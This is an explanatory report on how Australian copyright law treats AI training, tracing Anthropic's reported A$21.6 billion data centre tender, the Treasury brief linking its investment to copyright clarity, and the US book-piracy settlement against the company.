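# Anthropic's A$21.6 billion Australian investment plan and the dispute over copyright in AI training

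## How Australian copyright law treats AI training

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, was discussing a large investment in Australia while the Australian government was deciding on what terms AI developers could copy Australian books, songs, pictures and journalism. In July the Treasury released a brief that its officials had written on 30 March to prepare Treasurer Jim Chalmers for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The officials expected the company to say that its investment depended on clear copyright rules for AI training, and press reports linked this to a planned A$21.6 billion purchase of data centre capacity. Writers, musicians and publishers wanted the government to keep the existing legal principle that a developer that copies their work in Australia needs permission and usually has to pay for it.

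### How training copies works

Training means building an AI model by running large amounts of text, images or sound through it. The developer first gathers files and stores them as a dataset. It then cleans them, converts them to a format the software can read, and loads them in batches into the processors' memory. If the dataset includes a novel, for example, the model predicts what comes next in each passage, and the software measures the error and makes small changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce that error. After training, the company needs only the weights to run the model and answer users, a stage called inference, so it does not have to keep the novel.

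Nearly every step in AI training before inference involves copying works. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025), a summary of the Office's 2025 report, lists downloading, transferring and converting files among the acts that could be prima facie infringement. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) adds the temporary copies that developers make when they show works to a model in batches. Although the Office was applying US law, the technical process is the same in any country.

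Section 31 of the *Copyright Act 1968* (1968), available online from AustLII, gives the copyright owner of a literary, dramatic or musical work the exclusive right to reproduce it in a material form, publish it, perform it in public, communicate it to the public and adapt it. Training mainly involves the reproduction right. FB Rice's *Training AI in Australia*, a guide from an intellectual property firm, says that "material form" includes any kind of electronic storage, whether or not anyone can see the stored copy. The communication right matters more at inference, if the finished model delivers a substantial part of a work to a user.

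Learning from a work does not itself infringe copyright, because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, notes that developers can extract the patterns beneath songs and books without reproducing them note for note or word for word. Developers risk infringing copyright when they copy the works to extract those patterns.

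Under section 43B of the Act, also reproduced on AustLII, a temporary reproduction does not infringe if it is an incidental and necessary part of a technical process of using a copy. A developer might argue that this covers the batches in processor memory. But the section excludes temporary copies made from an infringing copy, so a developer that built its dataset unlawfully cannot rely on it, and a dataset stored on disk for months is hardly temporary. FB Rice's legal opinion is that section 43B and its companion on communications, section 43A, are too narrow for commercial training at scale. According to Thomson Reuters' *Copyright and AI*, Australian courts have not yet considered either section in a case about AI.

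### Fair dealing and fair use

A developer without permission needs a defence, and Australian and American law differ on what qualifies. Australia has fair dealing, which allows people to use a work without permission if the use is fair and fits one of a closed list of purposes. The section headings in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Copyright Act 1968* (2017) cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting news, with a separate section for court proceedings and professional advice.

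Research or study is the only purpose on that list that a company training a commercial model could plausibly claim. Its engineers do research in the ordinary sense of the word, but it would be harder to show that the use is fair. Under section 40, courts consider, among other things, how much of the work the user took, how the use affects the work's market, and whether the user could have obtained the work in a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price. All of these factors weigh against a developer that takes whole novels for profit when their publishers would have sold a licence. Chambers' *Copyright and AI training in Australia* concludes that the fair dealing purposes are unlikely to cover commercial training. No Australian court had heard a case on the question when that note appeared.

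The American defence of fair use has no closed list of purposes. A court weighs four factors case by case. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Pre-Publication Version of Report Regarding Generative AI Training* lists them as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. Developers argue that training is "transformative" because it turns books into something with a different purpose, an argument that fits the first factor. Under Australian law, a use outside the listed purposes fails however transformative it is.

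Even in the United States the outcome is uncertain. Two court rulings in 2025 held that training could be fair use (Stiel, Chen and Sebesfi, 2025, *Enforcing IP against AI training across borders*). In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the fair use defence for a legal search engine that aimed to compete with the publisher it had copied (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). That search engine generated no new text. *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports dozens of other American suits over AI training.

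### Why the location of the computers matters

Copyright is territorial. Under section 36 of the Australian Act, a person infringes by doing one of the owner's exclusive acts in Australia without permission. FB Rice explains that whether the Act applies to training therefore depends on where the servers do the copying, not on where the developer is incorporated or where its customers are.

If a company copies an Australian novel into a dataset in Oregon, trains a model there and sells subscriptions to businesses in Sydney, the novelist would have to rely on American law to challenge the training copies, because they were all made in the United States. The company would plead fair use. If the company does the same work in a Queensland data centre, every copy falls under the Australian Act, even though customers in Sydney would notice no difference between the two models. The novelist could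 then sue in Australia, and the company would have to produce a licence or show that its project counts as "research or study".

The picture library Getty Images ran into this problem in Britain when it sued Stability AI, whose image generator was trained partly on Getty's pictures. Like Australian law, British law has no general fair use defence. Its text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission, does not cover commercial use. The scraping, downloading and training had all happened on computers outside the United Kingdom, however, and Getty dropped its training claim during the final hearing. Stiel and colleagues expect that Getty would have met the same obstacle in Australia.

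Getty maintained a second claim, that Stability was importing an infringing article whenever British users downloaded the model's weights. The High Court rejected this in 2025 because the model did not store or reproduce the pictures. Under a similar rule in sections 37 and 38 of the Australian Act, importing a model infringes only if making it in Australia would have infringed. Stiel and colleagues think an Australian court would probably have reached the same result.

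That prediction could be wrong. In the same month a Munich court found against OpenAI over song lyrics that its model had memorised, so a court might be more likely to find infringement if a model can recite the novel. Getty has also appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. Even if Getty wins, the ruling might cover only some uses. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that weights enter Britain when a customer downloads them but stay abroad when the customer uses the model through a website. By the same reasoning, a company that installs the weights in a Sydney data centre imports them into Australia, but one that serves Sydney customers from Oregon does not. Running a model in Australia therefore carries some unresolved legal risk, but much less than training one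 there on unlicensed works.

So a company can sell its model in Australia and still hesitate to train there. Anthropic was supplying the design company Canva and the Commonwealth Bank before it opened its Sydney office, according to a company release attached to the Australian Treasury's *Meeting Brief* (2026). In the same release, Anthropic reported frequent requests for local computing capacity, particularly from organisations with rules about where their data may be kept. Inference in Australia would meet that need without training there. An *Australian Financial Review* article, also attached to the brief, described copyright as a hurdle to both training and inference. The law supports that description much more strongly for training than for inference. The difference matters for claims that link copyright to data centres, which can be used for either.

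Some dispute that Australian law deters training. FB Rice argues that a licensing rule makes costs and risks more predictable. Copyright Agency, the collecting society for text and images, pointed in its submission *Response to PC interim report* (2025) to two start-ups, Maincode and Sovereign Australia AI, that planned to build models from lawfully sourced content and had not complained about the law. Their plans are evidence that some developers will train under the present rules, but not that a company that wants text on Anthropic's scale could license enough of it. Copyright owners also have a grievance about territorial reach, since a rule about copying in Australia does not by itself cover the use of their works in other countries. In a later submission, Copyright Agency (2025) said it would separately seek compensation for Australians whose works developers had used overseas without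 permission.

### The possible rules, from most to least owner control

Voluntary licensing leaves copyright owners the most control. Owner and developer negotiate, and either can refuse a deal. This is the current law. Morrow describes requiring a licence in every case as the option Australia chose in 2026, but the government had already kept that rule in October 2025, when it declined to add a text and data mining exception. Parliament passed copyright amendments on 31 March 2026, which IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities* describes as covering online teaching and orphan works, meaning works whose owners can't be found.

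Voluntary licensing has practical problems. Thomsons' *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025), a law firm's account of the government's consultation paper, mentions the cost of negotiating, project delays and the difficulty of tracing every owner, with small developers hit hardest by the expense. In its response to the consultation paper, Copyright Agency said it knew of no market failure in licensing text and images. By March 2026 Copyright Agency (2026) was beginning to consult its members about licences for training and other AI uses, so at least part of that market was still being developed.

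A collecting society licenses works for many owners and shares out the fees, but normally only for members who have agreed. Extended collective licensing would also cover owners who never joined, unless they withdrew. A developer could license a large body of work through one agreement, including works by the many small owners it could never have approached individually. Owners would lose some control, since those who object would have to withdraw, and if too many did, the licence would lose its value to developers. Screenrights, the collecting society for film and television, supports this model, partly because it would give smaller owners better access to licensing.

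Under a statutory licence, copyright owners cannot refuse the use of their work but are still entitled to payment. *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) lists existing Australian licences for educational institutions, government use and the retransmission of free-to-air broadcasts. The user normally pays "equitable remuneration" to a collecting society, and the Copyright Tribunal can set the amount if the two sides cannot agree. A single licence for AI would let a developer use a whole category of material, and a novelist who objected could not opt out. Thomsons reports concern among Australian developers that the fee would put them behind foreign rivals who may train for free. It also reports the government's response that legal certainty might prove an advantage.

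Under an exception with an opt-out, developers may copy without asking or paying unless the owner has reserved the right. The European Union applies this rule to commercial text and data mining. The British government preferred a version of it until March 2026, when, as the Treasury's officials noted in their brief, it moved away without settling on a replacement. Most owners would probably earn less than under a statutory licence, because copying is free by default, but an owner who opts out in time can refuse outright, which a statutory licence never allows. A novelist who objects to AI and a publisher who wants revenue could therefore reasonably rank the two options in opposite order.

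Copyright owners have the least control under an exception that doesn't let them opt out. Morrow cites Singapore as an example of a country whose law expressly permits commercial training. Fair use has much the same effect when an American court accepts it, but the developer may learn whether the defence applies only after years of litigation.

### The parties to the dispute

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's Labor government decides which of these rules to propose, but it lacks a majority in the Senate. Its main opponent is the Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties. The Greens, a party to Labor's left, can supply the Senate votes Labor needs. David Pocock is an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory.

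Three departments are involved. The Treasury, under Chalmers, advises on the economy and foreign investment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, under Tim Ayres, handles AI policy and the government's expectations of data centres, with Andrew Charlton as the assistant minister for technology. The Attorney-General's Department, under Michelle Rowland, is responsible for copyright and runs the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a standing forum that dates from December 2023. The department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists participants including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Copyright Agency, Screenrights and APRA AMCOS, the collecting society for songwriters and music publishers. Anthropic was not a member in March 2026, and the Treasury told Chalmers that the company had made no submission to the department on copyright.

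## What Anthropic told the government: the A$21.6 billion plan and the Treasury brief

On Monday 13 July 2026 the Treasury released its brief for Chalmers under freedom of information law. That week Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* reported that, according to the brief, Anthropic had told the government that its proposed US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) investment depended on greater certainty about copyright. The condition is in the brief, which officials had written in March, but the sum comes from confidential tender papers that the *Australian Financial Review* had reported on a week earlier.

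### Contacts before the visit

Charlton met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025, the earliest of the prior meetings listed in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). By November the industry department and the company were discussing a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of shared aims. That month a deputy secretary of the department gave Anthropic the name of the official in charge of copyright at the Attorney-General's Department, and said the reference group would give its advice on copyright before the end of the year, according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Anthropic made no submission, although it knew whom to approach while the consultation was open. That may mean little, since the department was consulting the group's members and Anthropic was not one.

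Amodei and Charlton met at a hotel in Delhi on 18 February 2026, during an international AI summit. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026) lists what officials wanted from the hour. They sought large investments that would add to the electricity grid, and wanted to know whether Anthropic would repeat its American promises to pay for grid infrastructure and new power generation. They also hoped to understand the company's problems with Australian copyright law, how the law affected its business, and what alternatives it had explored "outside the Copyright Act". That phrase suggests the department was interested in solutions that would leave the Act unchanged. The department blacked out the part of the note about what Anthropic wanted.

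The next day Mizen and McGuire (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Meets with Labor's Andrew Charlton in India*, reported a warning from the owners of big data centres that Australia had to change its copyright rules quickly or miss out on meaningful AI investment. These owners hoped to rent space to companies like Anthropic, so they had a commercial interest in the change. The argument that copyright was holding back data centres appeared in newspapers almost six weeks before Treasury officials put a version of it in a brief.

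While planning its visit to Canberra, Anthropic told the industry department on 12 February that it would bring experts on several subjects, including copyright and infrastructure. On 4 March an Anthropic employee asked Charlton's office for a call about "issues related to model training". An adviser to Ayres suggested using part of a meeting on the memorandum, set for 12 March, and Anthropic agreed. These exchanges are in emails from another release by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The emails about the call do not mention copyright, although it is hard to think of another training issue that Anthropic would need to raise with a minister's office.

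The discussion between the two sides on 12 March is still secret. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released an official's notes of the meeting but blacked out the substance, citing exemptions for internal deliberation and for material received in confidence. The day after the meeting, Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary, sent Anthropic a revised memorandum and a draft confidentiality deed.

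Anthropic was more guarded about its plans in public. On 10 March it announced that it would open an office in Sydney. In the release, which Treasury officials later attached to their brief, it wrote that it was exploring extra computing capacity through partners that already had infrastructure in place and was in "early conversations" about longer-term projects. Data centre operators submitted their first proposals for more than a gigawatt of capacity that same month, according to the tender reports published in July.

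Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, wrote to Chalmers's office on 17 March to request a meeting with Amodei. He listed AI safety, national security, the spread of AI "in line with Australian values" and opportunities for computing capacity, but did not mention copyright. Yet the officials who wrote the brief understood that Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training in Australia, "particularly copyright reform", according to AFP's report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic raised copyright later or through another office. The emails that followed Sellitto's request deal with times, rooms and attendees.

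Anthropic was open about copyright with the industry department. On 24 March it offered to make its copyright staff available during the visit. Writer replied that he would welcome a meeting on copyright and would invite colleagues from the Attorney-General's Department. Anthropic accepted, and on 26 March it was still asking when the meeting would be. The emails end there and don't show whether the meeting took place. They show that Anthropic raised copyright with officials several times before Amodei arrived, mostly through the industry department, which wanted its investment.

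### What officials expected Amodei to say

The central sentence of the Treasury's brief begins "Anthropic will raise that" and goes on to describe the company's investment in model development, and in related infrastructure such as data centres, as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Officials were predicting what Anthropic would say. They may have learned it from the company's staff, as officials often do before a meeting, or taken it from the press, since the *Australian Financial Review* article attached to the brief, published on 25 March, made the same connection. The sentence is therefore better evidence of what the Treasury expected than of what Amodei told Chalmers.

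The condition is also narrower than most of the headlines about it. Officials mentioned data centres as infrastructure associated with model development, which means training. Read literally, the sentence covers data centres where Anthropic would build models but not those used only for inference, although officials knew of the newspaper's wider claim when they wrote it.

Anthropic's reason was that it wanted "certainty over their liability to rights holders", according to the brief as quoted by Australasian Lawyer. It wanted clarity about its obligations, including how to deal with the "long tail", the many small rights holders who are hard to identify and license one by one. Australasian Lawyer reports that the company did not ask for an exemption from copyright law, which the government had already ruled out. Officials were cautious about the long tail argument, writing that Anthropic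 "purport" that it impedes their efforts to buy rights.

The request for "clarity" was a request to change the rules, because existing law already made it fairly clear that training in Australia needs permission. Anthropic had no practical way to train lawfully on millions of works, some of whose owners it could not find. Making its liability certain would take a new licensing arrangement or a new exception, which is presumably why officials also used the word "reform". The request as reported does not amount to a demand to use Australian works for free, since a statutory licence would meet it and extended collective licensing might too.

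### The Treasury's reply

Treasury officials advised Chalmers to send Amodei to the Attorney-General's Department, according to Australasian Lawyer. They also suggested that he encourage Anthropic to "continue engaging with large rights holders" and negotiate licences under the current law. "Continue" implies that they believed such talks had started. The advice offered nothing for smaller rights holders, such as independently published novelists, who are not covered by deals with large publishers. It did not offer a change in the law either, and the government had told Anthropic that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception, according to Deccan Chronicle.

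The officials also prepared Chalmers for an argument about American law. Anthropic had claimed that fair use settled the matter in the United States, and Amodei had said publicly that training was highly transformative. The officials wrote in the Treasury note that the question was still open, with 81 lawsuits over AI and copyright under way there in February 2026. They added that the White House believed training was lawful but had said on 20 March that the courts should decide.

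Copyright was one of several obstacles in the brief. Officials wrote that AI companies often complained about slow environmental and planning approvals, and about approval systems that states and local councils control. The government was working with the states to speed these up. The Treasury also had its own power over any large project, because foreign investors need approval before they acquire certain data centre businesses, such as those that store critical data for the government. The department planned to include the government's new expectations of data centres, published on 23 March, in its screening of foreign investment. They cover matters such as energy, water, jobs and local communities. The Treasury's summary of them for Chalmers did not include copyright.

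### The meetings of 1 April

Amodei met Albanese, Ayres and Charlton at Parliament House on the morning of 1 April. The ministers' brief listed encouraging Anthropic's investment as the first aim. Its background notes included a short account of the copyright consultation and said the Attorney-General was considering next steps. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released a sentence that the industry department had blacked out, which said Anthropic had indicated that Australia was "high on its list of places to build data centres" as it looked for democratic countries outside the United States. Both departments withheld other passages, so it is not known whether these ministers received the same warning about copyright as Chalmers.

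There may be no official account of the conversation, because the meeting form released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources is marked "No" for both a departmental representative and a record of the meeting. Officials briefed the department's secretary for a separate meeting with Sellitto on 30 March and a dinner with Amodei on the night of 1 April, according to the department's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026).

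Chalmers's office tentatively scheduled Amodei for 5 pm. The Nightly's *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government* reported that Chalmers told journalists before the meeting that he expected it to be "all about the Australian opportunity" and about limiting the risks. He had already been sent a brief in which officials predicted a more awkward meeting. Neither his remark nor the brief shows whether Amodei stated the condition, gave a softer version of it or left copyright to his staff.

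Amodei said publicly during the visit that the company's early presence in Australia was not an attempt to change people's minds about copyright, according to Mediaweek's *Anthropic and Albanese shake hands on $555bn deal*. That is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's understanding that the meeting had been sought to discuss copyright reform. He may have meant that Anthropic was coming to Australia whatever happened to the law, which would be true of the Sydney office.

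### The memorandum of understanding

Amodei and Ayres signed the memorandum, the government's first agreement of this kind with a leading AI company, on 1 April. The two sides had negotiated the text closely, and on 6 February an adviser to Charlton told Anthropic that the government had accepted the company's changes with two minor exceptions. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), officials asked Ayres to approve the memorandum by 29 March so that the parties could sign it the next day. The signing was later moved to 1 April, the day of the announcement.

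The text published as Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) covers these areas:

- **Safety:** technical exchanges with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, and possible work with local universities.
- **The economy:** use of Anthropic's Economic Index, its data on how people use Claude, to study productivity and other effects in mining, farming, health care and finance.
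- **Infrastructure:** a commitment to follow the government's expectations of data centres, talks about energy supply and transmission, and forecasts of how much infrastructure advanced AI will need.
- **Local industry and government:** support for start-ups, research and training, steps to give local firms and researchers access to Anthropic's infrastructure, and possible work with the public service.

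The memorandum does not mention copyright, and neither does an unsigned draft that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released. The closest the memorandum comes is Anthropic's commitment to "upholding Australia's laws and values", which a rights holder could reasonably read as a promise to get licences. That clause would be of little use in court, however, because the parties stated that the memorandum has no legal effect. They also agreed that it gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in regulatory decisions and commits neither side to future arrangements.

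The memorandum also contains no investment figure, but The Nightly's headline called it a "multi-billion dollar deal". Mediaweek put $555 billion in its headline, which is close to what investors then thought the whole company was worth. The sum Anthropic (2026) announced was A$3 million in credits for using Claude, shared between four research institutions. The company repeated that it was exploring data centre investments in line with the government's expectations.

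w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment*, citing the *Australian Financial Review*, reported that copyright, even though it was omitted here, had come up in Anthropic's discussions with the data centre operators NEXTDC, AirTrunk and Canberra Data Centres. Anthropic had invited all three to bid for its business, so the warnings from data centre owners may partly reflect what Anthropic was telling them.

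### The tender for 1.4 gigawatts

The *Australian Financial Review* reported the tender on 5 July. Anthropic wanted at least 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, a measure of the electricity a site can supply to its computers, and hoped to be using 1 gigawatt by the end of 2027. It had approached the operators CDC Data Centres, AirTrunk, NEXTDC, Iren and Stack, which submitted initial proposals in March. Anthropic's executives met the shortlisted bidders in Canberra in April. The company preferred a single large campus but might divide the work among four or five providers. A decision was at least six weeks away. These details appear in Investing.com's summary, *Anthropic plans to buy 1.4-GW Australian data centre capacity, AFR reports* (2026).

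Capital Brief's *'Turning point'* compared the plan's size, 1.4 gigawatts, to almost the entire existing Australian industry. Anthropic may have been interested in even more. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney describes internal New South Wales government emails in which the company showed interest in up to 5 gigawatts in that state alone.

According to w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a project of this size could require US$12 billion to US$15 billion in debt and equity financing. The estimate, which seems to come from the tender papers, is about A$17.3 billion to A$21.6 billion at the exchange rate behind the A$21.6 billion figure. The headlines used the top of the range, and most reports described it as an investment by Anthropic. The company acknowledged that credit agencies rated it below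 investment grade, and it asked bidders to explain how they would underwrite the financing. This suggests that lenders and data centre operators would have put up much of the money, with Anthropic paying for the capacity over time. Anthropic was also willing to share the development risk if a bidder had not yet secured a site.

Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper on the tender. It confirmed that it was discussing local infrastructure, but Capital Brief noted its careful language, which often used "exploring" and "early conversations" and did little to confirm the reported scale. Investors were less cautious, and Iren's shares rose 13.1 per cent in New York the next day.

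Neither Investing.com nor w.media mentions a copyright condition in its account of the tender. Such a condition would also be hard to reconcile with the timing. Anthropic collected bids in March, shortlisted bidders by April and wanted a gigawatt running within about 18 months of the July report, while the government had rejected an exception and set no date for any other reform. That schedule would be a considerable risk if Anthropic needed a new law before it could use any Australian data centre. Anthropic may have been able to fill much of the capacity with inference. Or, because a tender commits the buyer to nothing, it may have planned to get prices and sites ready and wait for the law before signing. The reports do not show which explanation is right.

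### How the two stories became one

Journalists had begun to connect the tender with copyright before the brief came out. On 7 July, Capital Brief reported that Anthropic's ambitions depended on more data centres and on legal changes that the government had ruled out. The next day, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that the company wanted to be able to train its models legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing.

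Belinda Dennett, chief executive of the lobby group Data Centres Australia, told Capital Brief that investment on this scale would depend on reliable energy supply and the speed of grid connections and planning approvals. She did not list copyright, which is more telling because her members would have gained from a change that brought Anthropic's training to Australia. Her account also differs from the warning that data centre owners had given in February. Both could be right if copyright affects what a company does inside its data centres more than whether it rents them.

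The brief released on 13 July contained the sentence that seemed to prove the connection. Australasian Lawyer's opening paragraph attributes the US$15 billion to the Treasury, but its quotations from the brief include no investment sum. AFP's report quotes the same central sentence and also gives no sum. The advice and background notes that officials wrote for Chalmers contain no figure for the planned investment. On this evidence, the A$21.6 billion came from the tender, and journalists added it to a condition officials had recorded more than three months earlier.

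Neither the tender reports nor the Treasury brief, as quoted, shows that Anthropic made the A$21.6 billion plan conditional on a change in the law, although the combined headline implies it did. The tender reports mention no legal condition. The Treasury did expect Anthropic to make some investment conditional, but the quoted parts of the brief give no amount. There was some reason to combine the two accounts, since both concern Anthropic's plans for Australian data centres in the same months.

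Some coverage also made the request sound larger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, wrote that AI firms including Anthropic were "dangling billions in datacentres" for a copyright carve-out. Australasian Lawyer reports that Anthropic had not sought an outright exemption. It uses "carve-out" for an alleged cabinet proposal that Senator Pocock had called a "dirty deal". AFP wrote that Amodei had lobbied officials for "copyright reform", which is closer to the brief's language, but it reported what officials expected of the meeting as something he had done. Anthropic did not immediately respond to AFP's questions.

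### Anthropic's lobbying in November

By November Anthropic had hired three Australian lobbying firms with a total of 46 registered lobbyists, one of its largest publicly identifiable lobbying teams outside the United States. Eastmoney's *Anthropic加大对澳游说投资 推动AI版权规则落地以布局算力投资* (2026), a Chinese-language report of 23 November by the news agency Cailian Press, cites registration records for the figure. The lobbyists counted may well have other clients, so not all 46 were necessarily working on copyright for Anthropic.

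According to the same report, Anthropic at that point wanted a copyright framework that would give it clear legal protection when it trained models on Australian material. It argued that getting permission in advance for every work was unworkable, and that unresolved rules discouraged local investment. This is more explicit than the "clarity" in the Treasury's brief, because it rejects permission work by work, which is the core of the existing law. But by this account, Anthropic made a milder claim about investment than the Treasury had expected, saying only that uncertainty discouraged investment, not that investment was contingent on the rules.

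## Anthropic's American book settlement and the problem of many small rights holders

On 20 July 2026, a week after the Treasury released its brief, a federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval to a US$1.5 billion (A$2.14 billion) settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The two sides had agreed terms in August 2025, so Anthropic had recent experience of what copyright liability could cost when its staff began raising copyright with Australian officials.

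### What Anthropic copied

Three American authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder of the company, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The company knew that all three collections were pirated. It could have bought books, but preferred to avoid what Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog".

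Anthropic later became wary of training on pirated books but kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another large technology company soon reached one with a major publisher. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, for many millions of dollars. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

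### What the judge decided

In June 2025 Alsup ruled on each use of the books separately. He held that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. Alsup noted that the authors could bring a different case if infringing text reached users.

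He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, for the narrower reason that each digital file replaced a paper copy, which Anthropic then destroyed. He ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept those files permanently, including books it had decided never to train on, and Alsup refused to excuse the downloads just because it later used some of the books for training.

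This ruling almost removes the problem of many small rights holders for printed books in the United States. A developer can buy a used copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without finding the novelist. The same method would probably be unlawful in Queensland. This helps explain Anthropic's complaint about Australian law, since the company had found a way to get books in bulk without negotiating with anyone.

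### The sum and what it bought

The piracy claims remained, and they exposed Anthropic to very large damages. American courts can award "statutory damages", an amount within a set range for each work, without proof of the owner's actual loss. The usual minimum is US$750 a work and the maximum is US$150,000. For the 482,460 works eventually included in the settlement, damages could range from about US$362 million to US$72 billion. Earlier, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* cited a filing that estimated damages from five million unique works, which would come to US$3.75 billion at the usual minimum. In June 2025 Alsup put Claude's annual revenue at more than US$1 billion.

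Anthropic settled for US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 (A$4,300) for each of roughly 500,000 books. Based on the exact number of listed works, the figure is about US$3,100. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who approved the settlement, thought the lawyers' request for US$187.5 million excessive, and Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* puts their award at US$101 million. That leaves about US$2,900 per listed work before administration costs, and authors and publishers often have to share that payment. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), Graeber said the authors had got "a meaningful number" but hesitated to call the result an all-out win.

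Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), only books on an agreed list qualify. Each book had to have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Several Italian publishers and others asked for a wider list. Judge Martínez-Olguín refused, noting that owners of unlisted works keep their right to sue. An Australian novelist who never registered a book in the United States therefore gets no share of the money but can still sue.

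Owners of listed works gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying for its library and for training. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs and Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of their books. It did not get a licence for future training, so the settlement would not protect it if it copied the same books again in an Australian data centre.

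Anthropic also told the court that it had not trained its commercially released language models on any part of LibGen or PiLiMi. Alsup had found that the company used parts of both collections to train models. Both statements can be true if Anthropic never commercially released those models.

The case is nearly over, but payment has been slow. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported several appeals against the final settlement. Two law firms left out of the fee award have also appealed. According to Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the official website for claimants, the administrator expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026. These would cover about 70 per cent of each award, and claimants would receive the rest after Anthropic made its final payment into the fund.

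Books whose claimants disagree about how to split the money must wait for a later round. In October the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, which is not a party to the case, complained to the court that the process for these disputes was confusing, buggy and biased towards publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026). Martínez-Olguín had already rejected an objection that the official appointed to settle disputes would favour publishers.

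### Whether American law is settled

Treasury officials had cited 81 lawsuits under way in February 2026 to rebut Anthropic's view that fair use was settled. The figure matches a count in *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which the litigation-tracking website Chat GPT Is Eating the World has kept updating. The list includes every suit filed, even if a court later combines it with another, so "under way" slightly overstates the number of live cases. By 19 July the total had reached 128, including a few suits that the parties had settled or dropped, according to the website's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026). Music publishers filed most of the new cases in August, according to Kim's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026).

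Court rulings on AI training are divided, and the number of lawsuits does not indicate who will win. Two days after Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but rejected much of Alsup's reasoning. *AI Copyright* (Contreras, 2026) summarises Chhabria's view that training on protected books will "in most cases" infringe, because it creates a product that can flood the market with similar works. Meta won because the authors had not presented enough evidence of that harm, so other authors with better evidence could win on the same reasoning.

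The first American appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use, issued on 29 September 2026, went against Ross Intelligence, which had built a search engine to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Ross trained it on material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short editorial summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

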